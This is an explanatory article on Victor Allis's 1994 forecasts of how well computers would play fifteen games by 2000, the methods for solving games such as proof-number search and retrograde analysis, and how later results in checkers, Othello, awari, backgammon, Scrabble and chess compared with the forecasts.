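# Victor Allis's 1994 predictions of which games computers would master by 2000

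## What Allis predicted and how he reasoned

In his doctoral thesis, *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (1994), the Dutch computer scientist L. Victor Allis forecast how well computers would play fifteen well-known games in the year 2000. The forecast is in a table near the end of the thesis, which he defended in Maastricht on 23 September 1994. The predictions range from perfect play in games such as Connect Four to continued amateur play in Go. Allis had made them in 1990 with his supervisor Jaap van den Herik and with Bob Herschberg, and the three first published them in *Which games will survive?* (1991).

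The games came from the Computer Olympiads, which David Levy started in London in 1989. Programs play one another at these events, and human operators only pass on the moves. Allis announced the Maastricht edition in *3rd Computer Games Olympiad* (1991), where he described the event as "a kind of Olympic Games for computers and computer programs". His own programs won at Connect Four in 1989, at awari three years running from 1990, at Qubic in 1991 and at go-moku in 1992.

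Allis kept the games on the Olympiad programme that met five conditions. A game had to have two players, which ruled out Rubik's cube and poker. It had to be zero-sum, with one player's gain being the other's loss, so that cooperation could play no part. It could not be trivial, which ruled out tic-tac-toe and nim, because simple enumeration or mathematics yields the best strategy. It had to be well known in several countries, and skill had to matter. The last two conditions guaranteed strong human players to measure a program against. Luck did not disqualify a game as long as the better player tended to win, so backgammon and bridge qualified, although for bridge Allis had to count each partnership as a single player.

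He called the fifteen remaining games the Olympic List. Eight of them were backgammon, bridge, chess, Chinese chess, Connect Four, Go, Othello and Scrabble. The list also included checkers, his name for the game on the 8×8 board, and draughts, his name for the game on the 10×10 board. The other five were awari, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds; nine men's morris, in which players capture men by forming rows of three; go-moku, which is five-in-a-row on a 15×15 board; renju, which is go-moku with extra rules that restrict the first player; and qubic, which is tic-tac-toe in a 4×4×4 cube.

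Games appealed to him as a laboratory. A short set of rules fixes everything that can happen in them, so a program needs neither common sense nor natural language, and yet in 1994 humans still beat programs at most of them. Allis asked three questions about the list:

1. Which games can researchers solve, and with what techniques?
2. At which games will programs soon outperform the best human players, and what techniques will get them there?
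3. In which games will humans stay ahead for at least another decade, and what holds the programs back?

### The forecast

| Level expected in 2000 | Meaning | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | A known strategy secures the best achievable result from the starting position | Connect Four, Qubic, nine men's morris, go-moku, awari |
| Over Champion | Significantly stronger than the human world champion | Checkers, renju, Othello, Scrabble, backgammon |
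| World Champion | A rating close to the champion's, or an equally close match over many games | Chess, draughts |
| Grand Master | Able to beat most human players | Chinese chess, bridge |
| Amateur | Below that | Go |

Allis left the Grand Master level undefined. Tsan-sheng Hsu, who reproduced the forecast in the lecture *Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (2015), explained the level as beating most human players. The forecast was bold however that level is defined, because Allis expected programs to play perfectly or clearly surpass the world champion in ten of the fifteen games.

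The table dates from 1990 and Allis's comments on it from 1994. The gap matters most for the top row, because researchers had solved four of its five games by the time of the thesis. Two of those solutions predate the forecast. James Allen and Allis had each solved Connect Four in the autumn of 1988, and the three forecasters included Qubic without knowing that Oren Patashnik had published a solution in 1980. The other three games were real predictions. Go-moku was solved in 1992 and nine men's morris in 1993, and awari was still open when Allis reprinted the table.

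He would also have changed some of the other rows. By 1994 he thought renju without opening restrictions belonged under Solved, and professional renju, whose opening rules give both sides nearly equal chances, belonged at Grand Master level. He asked readers to treat the Over Champion entry as a compromise between the two, which makes it harder to score. In retrospect, he found his prediction of Grand Master level for bridge "somewhat optimistic". He would have preferred a Master level, but the table had nothing between Amateur and Grand Master, so he chose Grand Master. He placed Chinese chess below chess mainly because fewer people had worked on it. In Go, where dan grades rank above kyu grades, he did not expect a program to have even an amateur dan rating in 2000.

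Allis's table placed both chess and draughts at World Champion level, but elsewhere in the chapter he was less confident about chess and more confident about draughts. He called the defeat of the strongest human chess players "seemingly inevitable" but thought it unclear whether it would happen within the coming decade. He suggested that better hardware alone might be enough for draughts programs to surpass the best humans.

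It is uncertain whether the 1990 version included Go on the small 9×9 board. Hsu gives the 1991 paper as the source of the forecast, and his copy has this game as a sixteenth entry, at Grand Master level. The thesis table has no such entry, although Allis presented it as a reproduction. The extra entry is plausible because *The Computer Olympiads 1989–2021*, a survey in the ICGA Journal, lists 9×9 and 19×19 Go as separate events in both 1989 and 1990. Allis could have dropped the small board when he trimmed the table to the fifteen games of the Olympic List. But Hsu's copy is second-hand, and someone could have added the entry later.

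### What it means to solve a game

People used "solved" loosely in 1994, so Allis defined three senses of it. He took two of their names from Paul Colley and one from Donald Michie. All three definitions use the game-theoretic value, which is the result when both sides play perfectly.

- **Ultra-weakly solved:** someone has determined the value of the starting position.
- **Weakly solved:** someone has also found a strategy that secures at least that value from the starting position, for either player, with reasonable computing resources.
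- **Strongly solved:** someone has found such a strategy for every legal position.

The ultra-weak solution of Hex proves that the first player can force a win but doesn't show how. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to link two opposite sides. Exactly one of them must succeed, so there are no draws. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if moving second. If the strategy ever called for a cell that the extra stone already filled, the first player could place another stone anywhere. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win as well, which is a contradiction. The first player must therefore have a winning strategy. Hsu credits the argument to John Nash in 1949.

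Tic-tac-toe, which is a draw with perfect play, shows how weak and strong solutions differ. A player with a weak solution never loses but may only draw after an opponent makes a losing mistake, while a strong solution lets the player win after any such mistake.

Without the phrase about reasonable resources in these definitions, chess would count as weakly solved, because a program that searches every possible continuation to the end is, in theory, a perfectly good strategy. Allis had in mind a state-of-the-art computer and a few minutes per move. He counted a game as solved once it was at least weakly solved, though he admitted that this standard was odd in one respect. If the first player can always win, the solving program need not play well when it moves second, but it will still never lose a match in which it plays both sides equally often. Müller (2023), in *Solution Methods for Two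 Player Games*, still took these terms from Allis's thesis.

### Four properties of games

Allis compared the games on four properties to judge what programs could achieve. He set out this analysis in 1994, so it partly justifies placements that he and his colleagues had made four years earlier.

In a game of **perfect information**, such as chess, all players can see everything that defines the current state and its possible continuations. Bridge is a game of imperfect information because each player sees only part of the deal, and so is Scrabble, because the opponent's rack and the next tiles are hidden. Allis also classed backgammon as imperfect because the dice decide which moves are legal. With perfect information, there is always at least one best move. With hidden information, the best play may require choosing at random between moves in fixed proportions, which makes the right move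 harder to search for.

**Convergence** means that the number of possible positions shrinks as play goes on. Allis grouped positions by the number of pieces on the board and asked whether play mostly leads from groups with more positions to groups with fewer. Checkers converges, since captures remove pieces. Othello diverges for most of the game, since every move adds a disc. Shogi, or Japanese chess, does neither, because captured pieces can come back into play. Convergence matters because it allows endgame databases. A program starts from finished positions, whose results are known, and works backwards one move at a time until it has the exact value of every position with, say, seven pieces or fewer. A search forward from the start of the game can then stop when it reaches a position in the database.

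**Sudden death** means that a particular pattern ends the game at once, as five in a row does in go-moku. Othello lacks it, and its games normally last 55 to 60 moves. Sudden death helps a solver most when one side also has a clear advantage. The stronger player can then make a series of threats that each force a reply, so the program only has to follow narrow lines of play to a quick win.

**Complexity** covers two separate counts, and tic-tac-toe is small enough to work through both. State-space complexity is the number of legal positions reachable from the start. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds a cross or a nought, which gives 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements. Crosses and noughts alternate, so only the 6,046 arrangements with equal numbers of each, or one extra cross, are possible. Play also stops at three in a row, and excluding positions that require a move after the game has ended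 leaves 5,478.

For larger games nobody could count so exactly. Allis instead estimated the number of legal positions by taking a set of arrangements that was certainly too big, sampling it at random and measuring what share was legal. He tried the method on tic-tac-toe with ten runs of a thousand samples each. The estimates ranged from 4,920 to 5,983 and averaged 5,479, one off the true figure. That was partly luck, because an average over so few samples would typically miss by several dozen. But an error of a few per cent matters little when the quantities have thirty digits.

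Game-tree complexity is the number of end points in the smallest full search needed to solve the starting position. In tic-tac-toe there are nine possible first moves, then eight, then seven, and most games between sensible players fill the board, so the estimate is 9! = 362,880. This is about 66 times the number of positions, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position and each order is counted separately.

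For chess, Allis took an average of 35 legal moves per position and an average game length of 80 ply, where a ply is one move by one player. This gives 35^80, or about 10^123, end points. He estimated the number of positions at about 10^50 and thought the then-current figure of 10^43 was too low. For Go, he took an average of 250 legal moves and games of about 150 ply, which gives 10^360 end points, and he put the number of positions at no more than about 10^172. He acknowledged that these figures are crude. They use the length of tournament games in place of the search depth needed to solve the game, which nobody knows for chess or Go.

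### How far search could reach

Alpha-beta search was, and long remained, the standard way to search a game tree. It builds on minimax, which labels the final positions as wins, draws or losses, then works back towards the start, giving each position the value of the best move for the player whose turn it is. Alpha-beta gets the same answer but skips branches that cannot affect it.

Suppose that White's first candidate move secures a draw. The program turns to a second candidate and finds a winning reply for Black. It can ignore Black's other replies, because the first move is already better for White. The program keeps two bounds, alpha for the best result that one player has secured so far and beta for the other player's, and it abandons a position once its outcome can no longer affect either player's choice.

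How much this saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves, and it saves the most when it always tries the best move first. Proving that White can get at least a draw then requires examining one good move at each of White's turns and every reply at each of Black's. Proving that White can get no more than a draw requires one good move at each of Black's turns and every move at each of White's. Each proof's tree therefore branches at only half the turns. With b moves per turn and d turns, the full tree has b^d end points, and each proof has about b^(d/2), the square root of that number.

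With 35 possible moves at each of four turns, for example, the full tree has 1,500,625 end points, and a perfectly ordered search visits 2,449 of them. Real programs never know the best move beforehand, so they do worse. Allis took the result from a 1975 analysis by Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore. For chess, it reduces 10^123 end points to above 10^61, which is still far too many to search.

The alternative was to enumerate every position and store its value. Allis estimated that the disk space available to computer networks in 1994 limited this approach to about 10^11 positions. Hsu put the limit at about 10^13 from 2007 onwards. The next table lists Allis's estimates for the twelve games of perfect information and the level forecast for each.

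| Game | Positions | End points of game tree | Course of play | Sudden death | Forecast for 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine men's morris | 10^10 | 10^50 | Converging | No | Solved |
| Awari | 10^12 | 10^32 | Converging | No | Solved |
| Connect Four | 10^14 | 10^21 | Diverging | Yes | Solved |
| Checkers | 10^18 | 10^31 | Converging | No | Over Champion |
| Othello | 10^28 | 10^58 | Diverging | No | Over Champion |
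| Qubic | 10^30 | 10^34 | Diverging | Yes | Solved |
| Draughts | 10^30 | 10^54 | Converging | No | World Champion |
| Chinese chess | 10^48 | 10^150 | Converging | Yes | Grand Master |
| Chess | 10^50 | 10^123 | Converging | Yes | World Champion |
| Go-moku | 10^105 | 10^70 | Diverging | Yes | Solved |
| Renju | about as go-moku | about as go-moku | Diverging | Yes | Over Champion |
| Go | 10^172 | 10^360 | Diverging | No | Amateur |

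Only nine men's morris fell under the 1994 limit, with awari just above it. But other properties mattered besides size. Go-moku has vastly more positions than chess and was already solved, thanks to sudden death and the first player's overwhelming advantage. Othello has far fewer positions, but it diverges, so endgame databases don't help, and it has no sudden death to shorten the search. Chess formally has both convergence and sudden death but benefits little from either, because most games are decided long before few enough pieces remain for a database, and players usually fight over material well before anyone threatens mate.

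Playing a game well is easier than solving it, and to predict how well computers would play, Allis relied more on how existing programs had performed. Most of the strong ones combined a deep alpha-beta search with an evaluation function, a formula that scores unfinished positions. Such programs had already beaten the best humans at Othello, but they did badly at games where strong players rely on patterns whose consequences lie further ahead than any search could reach. Allis called the underlying weakness the "experience obstacle", meaning that programs could not learn patterns from past play and apply them flexibly in new situations. He saw traces of it in checkers, draughts and chess, where deep search made up for much of the weakness. He saw its full effect in Go and bridge, the two games in which he expected humans to stay ahead for at least another decade.

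## Games predicted to be solved or to stay unsolved

Allis judged the games still unsolved in 1994 by whether methods that had worked on other games could solve them. Four games had been solved by then. The first player can force a win at Qubic, Connect Four and go-moku, and nine men's morris is a draw.

Oren Patashnik solved Qubic with a program that searched for series of threats that win by force, and he chose the non-forcing moves himself. James Allen solved Connect Four with about 300 hours of alpha-beta search. A few weeks later, Allis solved the same game in 350 hours with a program that used nine strategic rules to settle many positions without searching them to the end. He later cut the time to under 25 hours by adding another rule and a new search algorithm. Ralph Gasser solved nine men's morris in October 1993 by working backwards from the end of the game. He stored the values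 of about 7.7 billion positions, then searched forward through the 18 ply in which the players place their men.

### Go-moku and proof-number search

According to *Go-Moku and Threat-Space Search*, by Allis, van den Herik and Huntjens, Japanese professionals had said for decades that the first player wins at go-moku, but nobody had published a proof. Even Vertex, the champion program of 1991, once moved first and played itself into a provably lost position. In August 1992 Allis's program Victoria proved that the first player wins in two common variants of the game.

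Victoria relied on proof-number search, the algorithm that had also sped up Allis's Connect Four program. It always works on the part of the game tree where a proof seems to need the least effort. Suppose the first player can choose between move A, which leaves the opponent six replies, and move B, which makes a threat and leaves only two. To prove that a move wins, the program must find a win against every reply, so A has a proof number of 6 and B has a proof number of 2. The first player needs only one winning move, so the starting position takes the smaller number, 2, and the program works on B.

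If the program finds a win against the first reply to B, B's proof number falls to 1 and the program keeps searching B. If it then finds that the second reply prevents a win, B's proof number becomes infinite. The starting position's proof number rises to 6, and the program switches to A.

The program also keeps a disproof number, which is the smallest number of unexamined positions that could together rule out a win. In the example it starts at 2, because the opponent needs one good reply to A and one to B. An unexamined position counts as 1 on both measures, and the program combines the numbers like this:

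| | First player to move | Opponent to move |
|---|---|---|
| Proof number | Smallest among the next positions | Sum over the next positions |
| Disproof number | Sum over the next positions | Smallest among the next positions |

At the first player's turns, the program follows the move with the smallest proof number, and at the opponent's turns, the move with the smallest disproof number. The search tree therefore grows deep where the opponent has few options, which suits a game with many threats.

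Victoria's other tool, threat-space search, looked for winning sequences of threats. It let the defender answer each threat with every possible blocking stone at once. If the attack still worked, no single block could have stopped it, so the program only had to choose moves for the attacker. The proofs took 11.9 days of processor time for one variant and 15.1 for the other. At the 1992 Olympiad, Victoria won every game when moving first and half its games when moving second, and took the gold medal.

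### Awari and retrograde analysis

Allis expected awari to be the next game to be solved. He estimated that storing the value of every position would take about 2 terabytes of disk space, and he thought the solution was several years away only because nobody treated it as a priority.

The method he had in mind was retrograde analysis, which Gasser had used for nine men's morris. Müller describes the basic procedure, which for a game of wins, losses and draws runs as follows:

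1. List all the positions and mark the finished ones with their results.
2. Mark a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a pass adds no new marks.
5. Use the rules of the game to score whatever is left. These positions are usually draws, because neither player can force a win.

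In a converging game, a program can do this in stages. Awari starts with 48 stones, and captured stones never return to the board. Once the program has databases for all positions with fewer stones than the current one, it can look up the result of any capture and only has to work out the moves that capture nothing. Awari also has a score, so the databases record how many stones each player will end up with.

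Romein and Bal reported in *Awari is Solved* (2002) that awari is a draw. They computed the values of all 889,063,398,406 positions, close to Allis's estimate of 10^12, in 51 hours on a machine with 144 processors. The solution came two years after the target date. Allis's estimate of the disk space was also about right. The machine had 1.4 terabytes of disk, and the finished database took up 778 gigabytes.

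Main memory was a harder problem than disk space. An earlier parallel method, which Henri Bal had published with Allis in 1995, would have needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory, but the machine had 72. Romein and Bal divided the positions among the processors. When one processor needed a value that another held, it sent the unfinished work there and continued with other work without waiting for an answer. They kept the less frequently used intermediate results on disk (*Solving the Game of Awari using Parallel Retrograde Analysis*, 2003).

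Allis had also suggested a less demanding method: building databases of later positions and searching forward to reach them. Other researchers tried this with databases of up to 40 stones, but the forward search didn't reach the databases quickly enough.

The solution also showed that strong programs had been far from perfect play. Romein and Bal used it to check the games between Marvin and Softwari, the two awari programs at the 2000 Olympiad. Marvin had found a best move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%. Marvin won the deciding game despite making 13 mistakes.

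### Renju

Renju limits the advantage of moving first by forbidding Black from making certain strong patterns, such as a line of six or more stones or two open rows of three with a single stone. White can exploit these restrictions by making threats that Black could only block on a forbidden square. A solver has to handle these extra threats, but Allis thought that renju without opening restrictions would take at most ten times as much work to solve as go-moku.

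Allis was right that a solution to Renju was near. Wágner and Virág (2001) showed that the first player wins. According to Hsu, they combined expert knowledge with a search for series of threats up to 17 ply long.

Allis expected professional renju to stay unsolved for the foreseeable future, because its opening rules remove the first player's advantage that had made go-moku solvable. Such rules typically let one player lay out the first stones and the other choose a colour. A proof that Black wins from an empty board doesn't solve the game under these rules, because the player laying out the stones will look for an opening that favours neither side. Professional renju appears to be still unsolved in late 2026, and Müller's 2023 survey of solved games doesn't include it.

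### Checkers

Allis called checkers "a likely candidate for solution in the future" but gave no date. He thought that combining endgame databases with a forward search might solve the game, although neither could alone.

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) proved in this way that the game is a draw. The proof used databases holding the value of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion in all, compressed into 237 gigabytes. Players must capture when they can, so pieces leave the board quickly and a forward search soon reaches a position in the databases.

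In the forward search, a manager program kept the unfinished proof on disk and used proof-number search to choose which positions to examine. It sent them to other computers, about 50 at a time during the last year. Each computer first tried an alpha-beta search with Chinook, the group's checkers program. If that didn't settle the position, it tried a version of proof-number search that needs less memory.

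Chinook usually returned only an estimate, so the manager first counted clearly favourable estimates as wins and clearly unfavourable ones as losses. After completing a proof on that assumption, it raised the advantage required and repaired the parts of the proof that no longer held. It repeated this until the proof no longer depended on estimates.

Black, who moves first in checkers, has seven possible opening moves. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that one leads to a draw and that the other six give Black no better than a draw. They needed to examine only 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three ply. The forward search covered about 10^14 positions. They estimated that alpha-beta search alone would have had to cover about 10^21, even under very optimistic assumptions, and that databases alone would have needed 5 × 10^20 entries.

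That second figure is also the number of possible positions in checkers, 500 times the estimate of 10^18 that Allis used. The method he suggested worked anyway, helped by much faster computers. The group spent seven years, from 1989 to 1996, building databases for up to eight pieces, and stopped because the full problem was still too hard. When they started again in 2001, they rebuilt the same databases in a month.

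### Othello

Allis's strongest negative prediction was that the chance of solving Othello in the near future was "extremely remote". Because the game diverges and lacks sudden death, he ruled out both endgame databases and the methods that had solved Qubic and go-moku. He also thought it had too many positions to list and a game tree too large to search from the first move to the last.

Allis thought Othello could be solved in the coming decades only if someone discovered a structure in the game that gave rules for proving the value of early positions.

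In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) used search to prove that the game is a draw. He modified Edax, one of the strongest Othello programs, for the task. He first listed the positions that can arise after ten moves, when 50 squares are still empty. There are 2,958,551, counting mirror images and rotations once and leaving out positions without a legal move. Edax spent at least ten seconds estimating the value of each. Takizawa then selected 2,587 positions whose predicted values, if correct, would prove that the game is a draw.

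To confirm these predictions, he searched from each selected position to positions with 36 empty squares, and Edax searched from there to the end of the game. When a result contradicted a prediction, his program worked out which further positions it had to solve. Edax solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and examined about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in the process. At the speed Takizawa reported, this would take a single 3 GHz processor core about 1,300 years.

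Much of this work went into positions where one side already seemed far ahead. A program that only has to play well can ignore such positions, but a proof has to cover them because the estimate of who is ahead might be wrong.

The result was a weak solution, which Takizawa described as only just meeting the standard. His program never loses, but it needs a lot of computing time in some positions and may fail to exploit an opponent's mistake. The forum user abulmo2 (2023), apparently Edax's author Richard Delorme, read the modified code and approved it in the discussion *Othello is solved (weakly)*.

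*Semi-Strongly solved* (Takizawa, 2024) defines a level between weak and strong solutions. A semi-strong solution covers every position that can arise as long as at least one player makes no mistakes, so a program using it can punish any error by its opponent. Takizawa has produced one for 6×6 Othello. Even at that size, an attempt at a strong solution ran out of storage after more than 4 × 10^12 positions.

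Most of Allis's reasons still held in 2023. Takizawa didn't list every position, use endgame databases or rely on sudden death. But Allis overestimated the size of the search needed. Even a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search would only have cut his estimate of 10^58 end points to about 10^29, which is still roughly 70 billion times more than Takizawa needed.

Part of the gap comes from how Allis made the estimate. He counted a position again each time it recurred, whereas a program can store the result and reuse it. He also assumed ten legal moves at every turn, but fewer than ten squares are empty near the end of the game. The last ten moves can be played in at most 10! = 3,628,800 orders, whereas his assumption allows 10 billion. Takizawa credited the way he had set up the search.

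The proof uses searches that reach the end of the game and no hidden structure of the kind Allis described. Edax's evaluation function helped to choose which moves to try first. Allis was right that the game would not be solved soon, since the solution took another 29 years, but he was wrong about what it would require.

His rule about diverging games was also too strong. Pentago, a five-in-a-row game on a 6×6 board whose quarters the players rotate, diverges because every turn adds a stone. It has 3 × 10^15 positions, according to Müller. Irving (2014), in *Pentago is a First Player Win*, nevertheless solved it strongly by retrograde analysis, in four hours on a Cray supercomputer. Divergence rules out a database only when there are too many late positions to store, as in Othello.

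### The 2002 survey and the games still unsolved

Jaap van den Herik, who had helped to make the 1990 forecast, returned to the subject in *Games solved: Now and in the future*. In this survey, van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) concluded that the size of the game tree matters more for solving a game than the number of positions. They also made a new forecast, for 2010, which Hsu reproduces:

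| Level expected in 2010 | Games |
|---|---|
| Solved | Awari, Othello, checkers |
| Over Champion | Chess, draughts, Scrabble, backgammon, Lines of Action |
| World Champion | 9×9 Go, Chinese chess, Hex, Amazons |
| Grand Master | Bridge, shogi |
| Amateur | 19×19 Go |

The new list no longer includes Connect Four, Qubic, nine men's morris or go-moku, which the 1990 table had correctly placed under Solved. Awari is still listed as a game to be solved, because it had not been solved by the 2000 deadline. Renju is also gone from the list. The 1990 table had placed it only among the games that computers would play above world-champion level, but the version without opening restrictions had since been solved.

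Of the three games that the survey expected to be solved by 2010, awari and checkers were solved in time and Othello was solved 13 years late. Eight years before the survey, Allis had been too pessimistic about Othello, which he thought could not be solved without a conceptual discovery. Schaeffer and colleagues were more accurate in 2007. They named Othello as the next popular game likely to be solved, but gave no date and warned that it would take considerably more computing than checkers.

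Draughts, chess and full-size Go all appear to be unsolved in late 2026. A chess game starts with 32 pieces. By 2012 researchers had complete databases for positions with up to seven, and Müller reported in November 2023 that work on eight was under way. In Go, where the full board is 19×19, researchers had solved boards of up to 5×6, and Müller's group was working on 6×6.

Takizawa suggested that chess might be the next major game to be weakly solved, though perhaps only after a theoretical breakthrough. Draughts looks much closer to being solved on Allis's figures. It is comparable in size to Othello, and it converges, so endgame databases would help. Allis's estimates for chess and draughts are no more reliable than the one that misled him about Othello, but those for chess are vastly larger than those for draughts.

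The neural networks that have made game-playing programs strong are harder to use for solving games. Müller points out that a strong player can concentrate on a few promising moves for each side, while a solver has to refute every move available to the losing side. The solver must therefore check enormous numbers of unlikely positions, and a neural network takes much longer to evaluate each one than a simple formula does. To reduce this work, researchers have trained networks to predict which positions will take the least computation to prove, and used them to guide proof-number search. They have solved some 7×7 and 9×9 openings this way in a simplified form of Go in which one player only has to stop the other from keeping any stones alive.

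## Games where programs were predicted to rival the best humans

A program can beat every human at a game without being close to solving it. Allis and his colleagues expected programs to surpass the world champion at five games on the Olympic List (Othello, checkers, backgammon, Scrabble and renju), match the champion at two (chess and draughts), and reach Grand Master level at one (Chinese chess).

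### Othello and checkers

By 1994 Allis thought the Othello prediction had already come true, because rating lists put several programs clearly above the best humans. He wrote that programs had played at the champion's level since 1980, when one called The Moor won a game against the reigning champion, though a single game is weak evidence. Michael Buro, who wrote the strongest program, Logistello, later argued that researchers had overrated the early ones. He tested Logistello against Bill, whose developers had thought it might be the best Othello player in the world. Searching eight or nine ply, Bill played only about as well as Logistello did searching three, a level Buro called mediocre by the human standards of 1997.

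That year Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, in all six games, by a total of 264 discs to 120. Against an equally strong opponent, it would have had about a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six.

Logistello owed part of its strength to learning. Buro chose the groups of squares to evaluate, and the program learned the value of each arrangement of discs on them at each stage of the game. It fitted more than 1.5 million values to 11 million positions from games against itself and another program. Allis considered the failure to learn from past play the great weakness of game programs. Logistello did learn from past play, but only about the groups of squares Buro had chosen.

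Checkers had a far more formidable champion, Marion Tinsley. In *One Jump Ahead*, a talk about his program Chinook, Schaeffer said Tinsley had won every match and finished first in every tournament since 1950. Chinook earned the right to challenge him by coming second in the 1990 US championship. When the checkers federations refused to sanction the match, Tinsley gave up his title and played anyway, for a new man-machine championship.

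Tinsley and Chinook met in London in August 1992. Tinsley won game 5, but Chinook won games 8 and 14 and took the lead. Chinook then lost game 18 after a technical problem and game 25 because of an error in its opening library. In game 39 it took risks to avoid a draw, and lost. Tinsley won the match by 20.5 points to 18.5, with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. Allis took this as proof that Chinook had reached World Champion level, and he thought it might well become the strongest checkers player in the world in 1994.

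The first six games of the rematch in Boston that August were draws. Tinsley then resigned the match and the title because of ill health. Doctors diagnosed cancer the following week, and he died in April 1995. Chinook kept the title by drawing a match with the grandmaster Don Lafferty in 1994 and defended it against him again in 1995. When it retired from human competition in 1997, it was rated 200 points above the best human. On the chess rating scale, a player with that lead should score about 75% of the points.

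Chinook met Allis's standard for Over Champion three years early, partly because Tinsley, its greatest opponent, had died. It never won a completed match against him, and some people maintained that in his prime he would have beaten it easily. The 2007 proof settled part of the argument, since a program that follows it cannot lose.

### Backgammon and Scrabble

Hans Berliner's backgammon program BKG had beaten world champion Luigi Villa as early as 1979, winning a short exhibition match by seven points to one. Dice can easily decide a match of that length. Berliner later analysed the games and found that Villa had made the technically correct play almost every time. BKG had missed the best play in 8 of the 73 positions where it had a real choice.

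The leading backgammon program in 1994 was TD-Gammon, by Gerald Tesauro of IBM. According to Allis, it had lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by 40 points to 39. It evaluated positions with a neural network, a formula with many thousands of adjustable weights, to estimate how many points a player could expect to win. Tesauro started the network with random weights and had the program play 1.5 million games against itself.

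TD-Gammon learned to evaluate positions without people telling it which were good, by using each of its estimates to correct the one before. Suppose the network values a position at 0.2 points for one player, and a turn later it values the new position at 0.5. The program adjusts the weights slightly so that the earlier position would score closer to 0.5. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the final estimate. Over many games, information about who won spreads back to earlier and earlier positions, and the luck of the dice averages out.

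Allis concluded that a neural network could learn the patterns of backgammon as well as the strongest humans could, and he saw no remaining obstacle in the game.

In 1998 TD-Gammon played 100 games over three days against the world champion, Malcolm Davis, and lost by eight points. Backgammon players can double the stakes during a game, and in game 16 TD-Gammon wrongly raised them to eight points. That game alone could have accounted for the margin. Davis and Tesauro both analysed the match and reached similar conclusions: apart from this blunder, the program might have played better than any human. By 2000 programs were level with the champions and perhaps ahead of them, but no match had shown them to be significantly stronger, as Allis had predicted they would be.

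Allis couldn't establish how good Scrabble programs were. Some people told him that the programs had already overtaken the best players and others disagreed, but he expected existing techniques to be enough to rival them. The strongest program was probably Maven, which Brian Sheppard had been developing since 1986. It didn't compete in the Olympiads.

A Scrabble position has over 700 legal moves on average. For most of the game, Maven narrowed these to 20 or 30, looking for high scores, useful letters to keep, and ways to stop the opponent from playing all seven tiles at once. It then simulated about a thousand short continuations and chose the move with the best average lead. When the tiles ran low, it switched to more exact searches.

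The Over Champion forecast for Scrabble probably came true by 1998. In 1997 the program Maven lost a two-game match to Adam Logan, one of the best players in North America. The next year it beat the world champion Joel Sherman and the runner-up Matt Graham, who played together as a team, by six games to three, and then beat Logan by nine games to five. These two wins are not decisive, because a program only equal to its opponents would win at least 15 of the 23 games about one time in ten. Analysis of the second match with Logan is better evidence. Maven lost about nine points a game to mistakes, while Logan lost about 40. Sheppard publicly challenged anyone who doubted Maven's superiority to play it, and nobody accepted.

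### Chess

The strongest chess program in 1994 was Deep Thought, whose estimated rating of 2550 placed it between 100th and 150th in the world. World champion Garry Kasparov had won both games of a match against it in 1989. His rating reached 2820 in 1997, 270 points above Deep Thought's, and a player that much weaker than the opponent should score only about 17% of the points in their games.

IBM had hired some of Deep Thought's creators to build a much faster successor, Deep Blue, which was meant to combine the power of a thousand Deep Thoughts. The team had first hoped to have it ready by 1992. Allis wasn't sure that speed would be enough, because many of a grandmaster's plans pay off so much later that a program can't make up for its missing knowledge by searching a few ply deeper.

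Deep Blue first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. The score was level after four games, but Kasparov won the last two and took the match 4–2. The machine searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, according to Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*. (This is Feng-hsiung Hsu, not the Tsan-sheng Hsu who reproduced Allis's forecast.)

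For the rematch the team more than doubled the number of special-purpose chess chips, to 480. But they thought the search was already good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation function. The new chips could recognise over 8,000 features of a position, up from about 6,400. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked with the team to find weaknesses. The builders agreed with Allis that more search alone wouldn't be enough.

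The 1997 machine divided its search into three layers. One processor examined the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to 29 others. These searched a little further and passed their positions to the chips, which searched the last few ply and scored the results. In the match, the machine averaged 126 million positions a second on its longer searches and typically reached close to 200 million in quiet positions.

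At its average speed, Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes, which let it consider every line of play to a depth of about 12 ply. With Allis's figure of 35 legal moves per position, a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search to that depth would examine fewer than 4 billion. Deep Blue examined more partly because its move ordering was imperfect, and partly because Campbell and colleagues gave up about two ply of uniform depth so that the machine could follow forcing lines much further.

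Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) recalled in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that most experts had expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six in the rematch. He won the first game. Deep Blue won the second with patient positional play that people had thought computers incapable of, and Kasparov hinted that a human had intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat gave a simpler explanation for the move that most surprised him. Deep Blue's first choice won material but turned out to give Kasparov good play in return, so the computer searched for about 15 minutes instead of the usual three and found a better move.

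The next three games ended in draws. In the sixth, Kasparov made a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move and resigned after move 19. Deep Blue won the match 3.5–2.5.

It is unclear whether Deep Blue reached World Champion level in Allis's sense. He required a rating close to the champion's or an equally close match over a large number of games, and his example was Chinook's 39 games against Tinsley. Deep Blue had no official rating, and the full 1997 machine played only six games in public. The result was also close. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position where he could have forced a draw by checking the king endlessly, and with that half point the match would have ended 3–3.

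Observers disagreed about how good Deep Blue was. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances, and noted that Deep Blue hadn't yet shown that it could beat other top grandmasters. Chabris (1997) called it one of the greatest chess players of all time. Levy (1997) placed it among the world's top four, along with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. If Levy was right, Deep Blue was strong enough for Allis's World Champion level, but he judged it on very few games.

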